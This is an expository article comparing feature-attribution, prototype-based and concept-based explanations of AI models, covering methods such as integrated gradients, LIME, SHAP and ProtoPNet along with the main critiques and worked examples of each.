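# Choosing between feature-based, prototype-based and concept-based explanations of AI models

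## Three kinds of explanation and what it means to choose

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into showing people why an AI model produces its outputs. It exists because most of today's best-performing models are black boxes. Their inputs and outputs are visible, but the computation in between involves millions of numbers or more, and nobody can follow it by reading them. Researchers have developed a large and rather disorderly collection of methods for explaining these models. Many of the methods belong to one of three families, and a developer who wants to add explanations to a product has to choose one family or find a reason to use several.

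A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose a user gives a bird classifier a photo of a red bird on a garden feeder, and it outputs "northern cardinal". Why did it produce that label?

A feature-based explanation would return the user's own photo with colours over it, known as a heatmap or saliency map. The head and crest might be bright red because those pixels contributed most to the output, while the feeder and leaves stay dull blue. A prototype-based explanation would draw a box around the crest and show beside it a similar crest on a different cardinal, cropped from one of the labelled photos the model learned from. A concept-based explanation could be text alone, such as "red crest, 2.1; thick beak, 1.4; black face, 0.8" (the numbers are invented), where each weight is how much the concept added to the score for "northern cardinal".

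In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) mocked up explanations of these kinds for Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds. The heatmap caption described the highlighted regions as evidence for the species. The prototype caption described boxed regions as similar to parts of photos the model had seen, and the concept caption described the presence of certain concepts as evidence for or against the species. So the heatmap shows users where the evidence is, the prototypes show what the bird resembles, and the concepts show which of its properties counted.

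Each kind of explanation is incomplete. When a heatmap highlights a bird's crest, the user has to guess whether the colour, the pointed shape or the sharp edge against the sky mattered. A matched patch is ambiguous in a similar way. In an example from *This Looks Like Those* (2023), a prototype network matched a patch containing the red throat of a ruby-throated hummingbird. When the researchers looked at several patches per prototype instead of one, it seemed that the prototype might represent more than the red throat. A concept list names the property, but only if the property is among the available concepts, and real lists are less tidy than the cardinal's. In one that *VLG-CBM* (2024) gives for a competing model, "a yellow head" had a weight of 1.96, the absence of a red crest had 0.99, and the concepts left off the list added up to 5.53.

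### What the three terms cover

A feature-based explanation, or feature attribution, gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The parts can be pixels, words or the columns of a table. For a model f and an input x with K parts, the attribution is a list of K numbers, which *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) writes as E(f, x). A loan application with 20 columns gets 20 scores. A small photo of 224 by 224 pixels gets 50,176, so people see the scores as colours rather than numbers. Some methods give negative scores to parts that counted against the output.

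A prototype-based explanation compares the input, or parts of it, with typical cases that a method has chosen or learned from the training data. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) summarizes this as "this looks like that". *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) distinguishes whole examples that represent a class well from prototypical parts, such as the cardinal's crest. Prototypes also exist for tabular data. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts income, where a prototype of a high earner might be a person aged 35 to 60 with a college or master's degree.

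A concept-based explanation uses human-level ideas that researchers have found in the model or built into it. Bodria and colleagues give the example of asking how sensitive the output "zebra" is to the presence of stripes. Either a person chooses which ideas to ask about, or a method extracts candidates from the model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore count sparse autoencoders as concept-based. These tools break a network's internal activity into many separate components, in the hope that a person can name each one.

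Counterfactual explanations are a further kind, included here only for comparison. They describe what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For example, "not that bad" in a film review might have to become "that bad".

### Distinctions that cut across the families

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that analyses a model after training without changing it. LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular feature attribution methods, are post hoc, and Bodria and colleagues list both as usable with any model and any type of data. In a model that is interpretable by design, the explanation is part of the model's own computation. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first scores a photo for concepts such as "red crest" and then computes the species from those scores.

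Each family includes both post hoc and built-in explanations. Karolczak and Stefanowski point this out for prototypes, and it is also true of concepts. Even feature scores are built in when the model is a simple weighted sum of its columns. A researcher who compares a post hoc heatmap on one network with the concept list of a bottleneck model has therefore changed both the model and the form of explanation, and may not know which change caused any difference in the results. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where these are feasible, but many modern models, including large language models, have no known version that is interpretable by design. For those, post hoc methods are often the only option.

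Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. The cardinal heatmap is local. A gallery of all the typical cardinals the classifier uses for comparison is global, and so is a measure of how strongly stripes push the output towards "zebra" across many photos. A birdwatcher with one doubtful photo needs a local explanation, but an engineer deciding whether to release the classifier would learn little from a single heatmap.

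Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Researchers can test the faithfulness of feature attributions by removing the parts of the input with the highest scores and measuring how much the model's performance falls. If a heatmap highlights the crest, but blanking it out barely changes the model's score for "northern cardinal", the heatmap was probably wrong about the crest.

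Ease of understanding is a separate property from accuracy, and Subhash and colleagues describe a frequent tension between the two, because an accurate account of how a model reaches its output tends to take more mental effort to follow. Suppose the bird classifier had come to depend on the feeder because so many of its training photos showed cardinals at feeders. The feeder would then be a spurious signal, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The user would prefer a neat list headed "red crest" to an accurate heatmap highlighting the bird seed, but the list would mislead them about what the model relies on.

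The right balance depends on the use. A loan applicant who acts on a list of features needs every item to be correct and probably needs the list to be short. A scientist searching a model of protein interactions for new leads can weed out false positives and has time for a long list. Subhash and colleagues use these two cases to argue for identifying which properties a setting requires before choosing a method.

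Faithfulness is also not enough by itself. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it necessary in most cases, but add that a correct explanation can still be too coarse to give any insight. *Explanation for Whom?* gives a different reason, which is that faithfulness describes how an explanation relates to a model and has little to do with the question a person wants answered. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility to the user and usefulness for the user's purpose as separate aims that must be evaluated separately.

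Post hoc methods raise a more basic worry. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that an explanation which captured everything a black box computes would be the same model in readable form, so the model would no longer be a black box. Any post hoc explanation of a real black box must therefore be unfaithful to some degree, or of unknown faithfulness. The argument is sound but limited, because an incomplete explanation can still be accurate about the part it covers. It is a stronger reason to test post hoc explanations than to abandon them.

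### Two confusions of vocabulary

The most confusing term is "feature". In "feature-based explanation", a feature is a part of the input. In mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, a feature is usually something inside the model, but researchers disagree on what. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four candidates: a single neuron, a direction, a component learned by a sparse autoencoder, and a node in a circuit (a small subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour).

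At each stage of its computation, a network represents a photo as a long list of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point a in a high-dimensional space. A direction v in this space is a feature if the dot product of v and a varies systematically with some property of interest, such as how stripy the photo is. The same idea underlies concept activation vectors, a well-known concept-based method. A "feature" in this sense is therefore much closer to what the explanation literature calls a concept than to a pixel.

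Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use "feature-based explanations" to mean explanations in terms of a network's internal representations, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the rest of XAI. They also find that "feature" is used inconsistently within mechanistic interpretability, sometimes for the internal component and sometimes for what it represents in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, avoid part of the problem by discussing input attribution and concept-based approaches under separate headings and keeping "feature" for units of a network's representations. Usage is looser still in other work, such as a 2022 comparison by Humer and colleagues, cited by Vlases and Morrison (2026) in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable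 AI*, whose title treats "attribution-based" and "feature-based" explanations as different things.

Prototypes are also easy to confuse with other example-based explanations. Two of these are the nearest neighbour, which is the training case most similar to the input, and the influential training case, which did most to shape the output. All three can look alike on a screen but give the user different information. A prototype of the northern cardinal is typical of the species, while the nearest neighbour of a particular photo might be a wet, scruffy cardinal photographed from the same angle.

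Many user studies show people nearest neighbours, and their results can easily be mistaken for results about prototypes. For example, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists the image classification study by Taesiri and colleagues as a test of nearest neighbours in its survey of experiments. Kim and colleagues separated the two in their Merlin mock-ups, using whole training photos for the example-based explanation and boxed parts for the prototypes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) instead classes both prototypes and counterfactuals as example-based methods.

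Some of this untidiness comes from the methods themselves. Karolczak and Stefanowski at one point call ProtoPNet, an influential image classifier built on prototypical parts, a concept-based architecture. This is reasonable, because a part that groups many pixels or several columns into one recognisable unit is close to being a concept. But it lacks a name, and the example of the hummingbird's throat suggests that such parts can be hard to name.

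### Positions on the choice

In practice, either a developer fixes the form of explanation in advance for everyone, or the user picks from a menu. Vlases and Morrison describe how both approaches can fail. They write ω for the user's state of uncertainty, which consists of the input, the output and the particular gap in the user's understanding, and E\*(ω) for the set of techniques that could close that gap. The choice fails when the technique is not in E\*(ω). This can happen because users who know what puzzles them may not know which technique addresses it, or because a developer who knows the techniques may not know what puzzles the user.

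One family of explanations would be the best outright only if it were at least as good as the others for every task and audience, and better for at least one. Advocates of a family argue that it is the right default, and they seldom need to claim more than that.

Those who favour feature attribution can point out that the common methods work on pictures, text and tables without changes to the model. Advocates of concept-based explanations reply that people don't identify a bird by its pixels, and that users must work out for themselves what a pixel's score means. Karolczak and Stefanowski draw on the psychology of categories to argue that lay users should see prototypes first, because people classify things by comparing them with a typical member. They want feature scores to remain available for closer auditing.

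Pluralists think it is a mistake to look for a default method, because a method that is excellent for one question may be useless for another. In an example from Vlases and Morrison, a person who wants to reverse a decision needs a counterfactual, whereas a person who wants to learn about a subject may be better off with a global explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) also concludes that a universally preferable explanation is unlikely to exist, because users, tasks and levels of expertise vary. Under the pathology recommendations, the choice depends on the question, the model's architecture and the setting, such as a research laboratory, a submission to a regulator or a clinic.

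Sceptics doubt that the family of explanation matters much. Fok argues that an explanation helps someone decide only so far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. If a model answers that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check by tracing it. Most tasks allow no such check "regardless of explanation method", and by this argument even faithfulness is largely irrelevant. The argument applies to people who make decisions with an AI's advice, and explanations may still help engineers debug or audit a model. Afroogh and colleagues also favour checking. They would have experts test and certify a system's outputs instead of giving users post hoc explanations to win their trust, though they exempt models that are interpretable by design.

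Even on the sceptical view, the kind of explanation can make a difference, because Fok treats verification as a matter of degree that depends on the person, the task and the explanation. A birdwatcher can check the model's label by comparing their own bird with a training photo of a cardinal, but a heatmap of their bird may give them nothing to check the label against.

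## The case for feature attribution

Convenience is a large part of the case for feature attribution. A developer who has already trained a loan model or a bird classifier can add feature scores without retraining the model, labelling concepts or storing typical cases. The rest of the case is that a few of the methods follow mathematically from short lists of requirements that seem hard to reject.

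### Gradients and heatmaps

The simplest heatmap shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is more complicated, but for tiny changes to one photo it behaves almost like a weighted sum. The weights of that sum are the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for "northern cardinal" changes with each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. Each pixel has three colour values, so the method takes the largest of the three gradients, ignoring their signs, and colours the pixel accordingly.

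The gradient can be zero for a feature that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. In the same way, an unmistakable red crest might get a low score because making it slightly redder no longer changes the output.

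Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

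*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness is impossible without a baseline. Suppose a model gives every applicant a score of 0.5. It ignores every column, so every column should get an attribution of zero, but zeros can't add up to 0.5. They can add up to the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline score, because that difference is also zero.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works with the last convolutional layer of an image network instead of the pixels. This layer outputs many small grids, often 14 by 14, each showing where in the photo some pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient, over that grid, of the score for a label such as "cardinal". It then adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the photo. The heatmap is coarse, but it depends on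 which label the user asks about. In a photo of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog". Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, gives almost the same picture for both labels.

### LIME and SHAP

Gradients require access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to need only the model's outputs. To explain a photo, LIME divides it into patches of similar pixels, makes thousands of copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then looks for a simple weighted sum g that predicts the model's outputs from the patches that are still visible. The best g is the one that minimises

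$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where z is an altered copy, z′ lists its visible patches, f is the model and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. LIME also limits the number of patches that g can use, so that a person can take in the result. The weights in g are the explanation. For text, the method removes words instead of patches.

When Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on classifiers simple enough for them to know which words mattered, it found over 90% of those words. But they note that no choice of image patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia photos "retro", because the tint covers the whole photo. LIME's weighted sum may also fit badly if the model's output varies erratically even close to the input.

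Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all express a prediction as a sum of contributions. Their own method, SHAP, takes its way of dividing up the credit from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for sharing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds, over every order in which the features could become known:

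$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here F is the set of all features, and |S| is the number of features in S.

Suppose a loan model uses only income and debt. For one applicant, its score is 0.50 with neither known, 0.60 with income only, 0.35 with debt only and 0.40 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
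|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Debt, then income | 0.40 − 0.35 = +0.05 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.075 | −0.175 |

The two values sum to −0.10, which is the change from 0.50 to 0.40. This applicant's debt lowered the model's output by more than twice as much as their income raised it.

With 20 columns there are over a million possible sets S, so software usually estimates the values. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's procedure returns Shapley values if it uses a particular formula for π and drops the limit on complexity. Their formula gives most weight to copies with nearly all the features, which show what is lost when one goes missing, and to copies with hardly any, which show what a feature contributes by itself.

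Most models can't run with a blank column, so the usual way to get a prediction from "debt only" is to fill in the incomes of many other people and average the results. These can be people with similar debts (the conditional version) or applicants in general (the marginal version). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but the most common software uses the marginal one, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). The conditional version can give income a large score in a model that ignores income, because income helps predict debt. The marginal version avoids this, but it runs the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage.

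### The advocates' argument

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people won't use a model they don't trust, and that accuracy alone is not enough to earn trust. One of their classifiers was 94% accurate at telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. LIME, their explanation method, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new set of websites about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. Because LIME treats every model as a black box, developers can use it to compare very different models, including kinds that don't exist yet.

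The mathematical argument comes from a weakness in the blanking-out test of faithfulness. A fall in the network's output may mean that the blanked pixels mattered, or that the network was not trained on photos with holes in them. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated these possibilities, so they wrote down axioms that an attribution method should satisfy. For example, a feature that the model ignores should get zero attribution, and two networks that always give the same outputs should get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature should get some attribution. They proved that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path from baseline to input that treats interchangeable features equally.

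Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three requirements for feature attribution. The contributions must add up to the model's output, missing features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

These results single out two different methods. Suppose a score equals the lower of two ratings, and an applicant has ratings of 1 and 3, compared with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the rating of 1, because the lower rating sets the score. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither rating can raise the score above 0 without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who chose a very similar example, admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. The axioms rule out many bad methods but don't settle which of the good ones to use.

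Feature attribution is widely used. *Explainable AI in healthcare* covers 36 studies, of which about 21 used SHAP, 12 Grad-CAM and 11 LIME, and many used more than one. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of 22 lifestyle and health studies that explained their models used SHAP, and its use rose markedly in 2025. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 21 of 32 studies used Grad-CAM or a related method, and just one used a prototype network.

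The pattern extends beyond medicine. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 language-technology experts, of whom eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. Of those firms, 81% had some explainability method, most often a ranking of features or Shapley values, according to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

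Scientists also use these scores to look for new hypotheses. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 56 papers that did this with explainable AI, 39 of them with SHAP. SHAP's share is probably inflated because "SHAP" was one of the search terms. Popularity is also weak evidence of quality, since a method that works on any model and comes in a free software package would spread even if its scores were often misleading.

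### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A convincing heatmap of a bird may reflect nothing the network learned, because a program that only traces edges would highlight the bird too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned was left. A heatmap that explains what the network learned should change drastically as the weights are replaced.

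The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation hardly changed, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's output by the Grad-CAM map. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the digit's shape explained its label.

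With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the shapes in the photo remain visible. Someone glancing at the heatmap could miss the change, but a program comparing the signed scores would detect it.

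Two replies argue that these checks are less decisive than they look. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested guided backpropagation on constructed images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, the method highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the check.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to both the scoring and the procedure of these checks. Under a common measure of how much a heatmap has changed, random noise scores best, so noisy methods have an unfair advantage. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the higher layers can't either, so an accurate heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. When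 Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than both the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

The point about lower layers is valid, but it doesn't justify a map that stays the same when every layer is random. The checks are still useful for catching a method that ignores the model on a particular task, but they are a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

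### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 21 of whom had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where the first explanation listed a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and the second listed it as a reason against.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, a pair of methods usually put the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of a photo or single pixels. LIME's and SHAP's rankings of patches had a correlation of 0.90, while the correlation was 0.001 when integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photo) ranked pixels. Agreement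 on the top five features looked better for a model that predicts reoffending from seven features, but any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three.

In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, practitioners either resolved these conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey reply that the question of which method is correct is usually badly posed, because each method makes its own assumptions about what to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be absent. In the loan example, income added 0.10 by itself and 0.05 once the debt was known, and its Shapley value was 0.075. All three numbers are right, but they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey therefore want studies to report their assumptions, and they provide a ten-item checklist. *GRANITE* (2026) goes further by tracing disagreements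 to how methods fill in missing features and how they handle joint effects between features. It then searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

This reply should satisfy a statistician who can choose the question first, but it is less helpful to a loan officer with two opposite accounts of a bankruptcy. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a more direct fix by training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with a setting for how much agreement to require. This makes the explanations less confusing, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

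Explanations also vary between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models with identical predictions gave importance to different features in over a third of cases. In one example, two models rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for one (38% of the importance) and age for the other (42%). Models can reach the same answer in different ways, and an accurate explanation should reflect that, so such differences aren't necessarily a fault in the attribution method. But because a feature score describes one particular model, it is a mistake to read it as a fact about crime or credit.

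Correlated features make the problem worse. If income and monthly spending carry nearly the same information, one training run might produce a model that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on spending. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it always ranks one feature above the other. The proposed fix is to average the scores over many models. Income and spending then score about the same, which describes the data better but no longer exactly describes the model that refused the loan.

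### The impossibility theorems

The most serious criticism concerns how people use the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who wants to know how a model would respond if one feature changed a little. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a pay rise would help, or an auditor might want to know whether the model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

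Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough to take on many different shapes, as ordinary neural networks are, and that the baseline includes some cases outside the small range of interest. Under these conditions, any test based only on the feature's score satisfies

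specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent, both in the worst case over models. Random guessing does equally well.

If a model's only input is income, completeness requires the income attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score in the baseline population. Changing the model only for much richer people shifts that average, so we can give the attribution any value without changing the effect of a small pay rise for the applicant. In the same way, we can give identical attributions to a model where a pay rise helps the applicant and one where it hurts.

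A worst-case theorem might not matter much for ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied individual features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, at predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to chance, but the researchers tested single pixels, which is not how people read heatmaps.

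The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, although Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and most methods are accurate when the model is linear. As *Null importance* (2026) sets out, if the model ignores a feature all the way from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients must give that feature zero. A zero score doesn't show that the model ignores the feature, but people do read scores that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

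Defenders of SHAP can fairly reply that it was never meant to predict the effect of a change. The −0.175 for debt correctly explains why this applicant scored below the average, but it doesn't show what would happen if they paid off £1,000. To find that out, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. This answers the user's question, but it can take a lot of computation. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of models that react to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. More broadly, they advise defining the task before choosing a method, which the field has often neglected. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 and found that 77% proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed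 to achieve.

Another repair is to score groups of features rather than each feature separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions if these contain a group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed in such cases. In the loan example, income and debt would share a single score of −0.10, and nobody would have to decide how to divide it. However, the applicant would no longer learn that their income had counted in their favour.

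## The case for prototypes and examples

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photo of a dog for which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Grad-CAM's heatmaps do depend on the label, but even they don't show why a dog's face is evidence for a husky. Advocates of prototypes aim to explain this.

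### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the basis for many later prototype models. First, an ordinary image network, the encoder, turns a 224 by 224 pixel photo into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a list of a few hundred numbers describing one patch of the photo. A prototype is a list of the same length. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, or 2,000 in all.

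To classify a photo, the network measures the squared distance d² between every prototype and every cell. It then converts each distance into a similarity score:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores log(1/0.0001), or about 9.21, a squared distance of 0.25 scores log(1.25/0.2501), or about 1.61, and a squared distance of 4 scores log(5/4.0001), or about 0.22. The score approaches zero as the distance grows, so one very close match can outweigh many loose ones.

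The network keeps only each prototype's highest score among the 49 cells, so a cardinal's crest counts equally wherever it appears in the photo. For each species, the last layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by that species' weights and adds the results. The network then predicts the species with the highest total. In a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker that Chen and colleagues tested, the head matched a prototypical woodpecker head with a score of 6.499, and the wing matched a prototypical wing with a score of 4.392. If both weights were 1, these matches would add 10.891 points to the woodpecker's total.

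Training has three stages. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong predictions, pulls at least one patch of each photo towards a prototype of the correct species, and pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species.

The second stage is projection, which replaces each prototype with the encoding of the nearest patch from a training photo of the same species. Before projection, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture, but afterwards the software can crop out the matching patch and show it to the user. Chen and colleagues prove that projection can't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning species has a large enough lead.

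The last stage pushes the weights between a prototype and the wrong species towards zero. This discourages the network from classifying a bird as a cardinal because it doesn't look like a jay.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six different image networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. Accuracy with prototypes ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 higher. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best models of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes per species.

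### Adding examples to a trained model

A developer can also show examples without training a new model. The simplest way is to compare encodings and retrieve the nearest neighbours of the user's photo.

MMD-critic chooses a small set of whole cases, called prototypes, to represent a dataset. It minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of data differ, between the prototypes and the dataset. It then adds "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. For a set of cardinal photos, the prototypes might be ordinary adult males and females, and a criticism might be a moulting bird with no crest. ProtoDash also chooses prototypes, but gives each one a weight that shows the user how much of the data it represents. Both methods can run on the data alone. Their prototypes then describe the data and may have little to do with why a model produced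 a particular output.

Influence functions depend on the model. They estimate, without retraining, how its output would change if training had given one example slightly more or less weight, so they are mainly a debugging tool.

Newer methods bring prototypical parts to networks that were trained without them. *EPIC* (2025) reorganises the outputs of a trained classifier's final layers so that prototypes can illustrate them, without changing the classifier's predictions. *ProDG* (2026) generates its prototypes, which helps when a developer has the model but not the training data.

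### Reasoning from cases

One argument for prototypes is that experts already explain themselves this way. Chen and colleagues give the example of radiologists comparing a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends using real patients as prototypes where possible, so that a doctor can open the medical record behind the comparison. A matched patch from a scan gives the doctor much less information, but *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, points out that some developers also describe this as reasoning from cases.

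Some evidence suggests that prototypes help people understand a model. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study in which two groups of 25 people had to predict what an AI agent would do in a car-racing game. Prototypes helped people foresee the agent's failures without making them more confident overall. The study compared prototypes with no explanation, so it doesn't show that they work better than heatmaps. Users of *EPIC* had trouble recognising when the model was wrong, as people often do with other kinds of explanation.

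The other part of the argument is that prototype explanations can be more faithful to the model. ProtoPNet chooses a species by adding up similarity scores, and it can show the user those same scores. A LIME heatmap comes from a second model, which may approximate the first one inaccurately.

Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's inventors, argues on these grounds that people should not use black boxes with post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. Rudin points out, as Afroogh and colleagues later did, that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that is right about 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

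An explanation can predict a black box's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Race is correlated with both in the datasets Rudin has used, so a second model could imitate the first fairly accurately with a rule based on race. A defendant would read that the prediction depended on their race, although the original model never used it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use.

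Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate for tables with meaningful columns, though developers often defend them on those grounds. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, whereas understanding the results helped the team correct its data and improve the predictions significantly.

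This is a strong argument for using simple models where they work, but not for prototypes in particular. A loan officer would probably find a few clear rules more useful than an example of a typical borrower. Images are a harder case because deep networks perform much better on them than simple models do. ProtoPNet was designed to keep most of that performance, but only its last part is easy to interpret. Its encoder is as much a black box as any other image network, so how well ProtoPNet explains a prediction depends on whether people can tell what its similarity scores measure.

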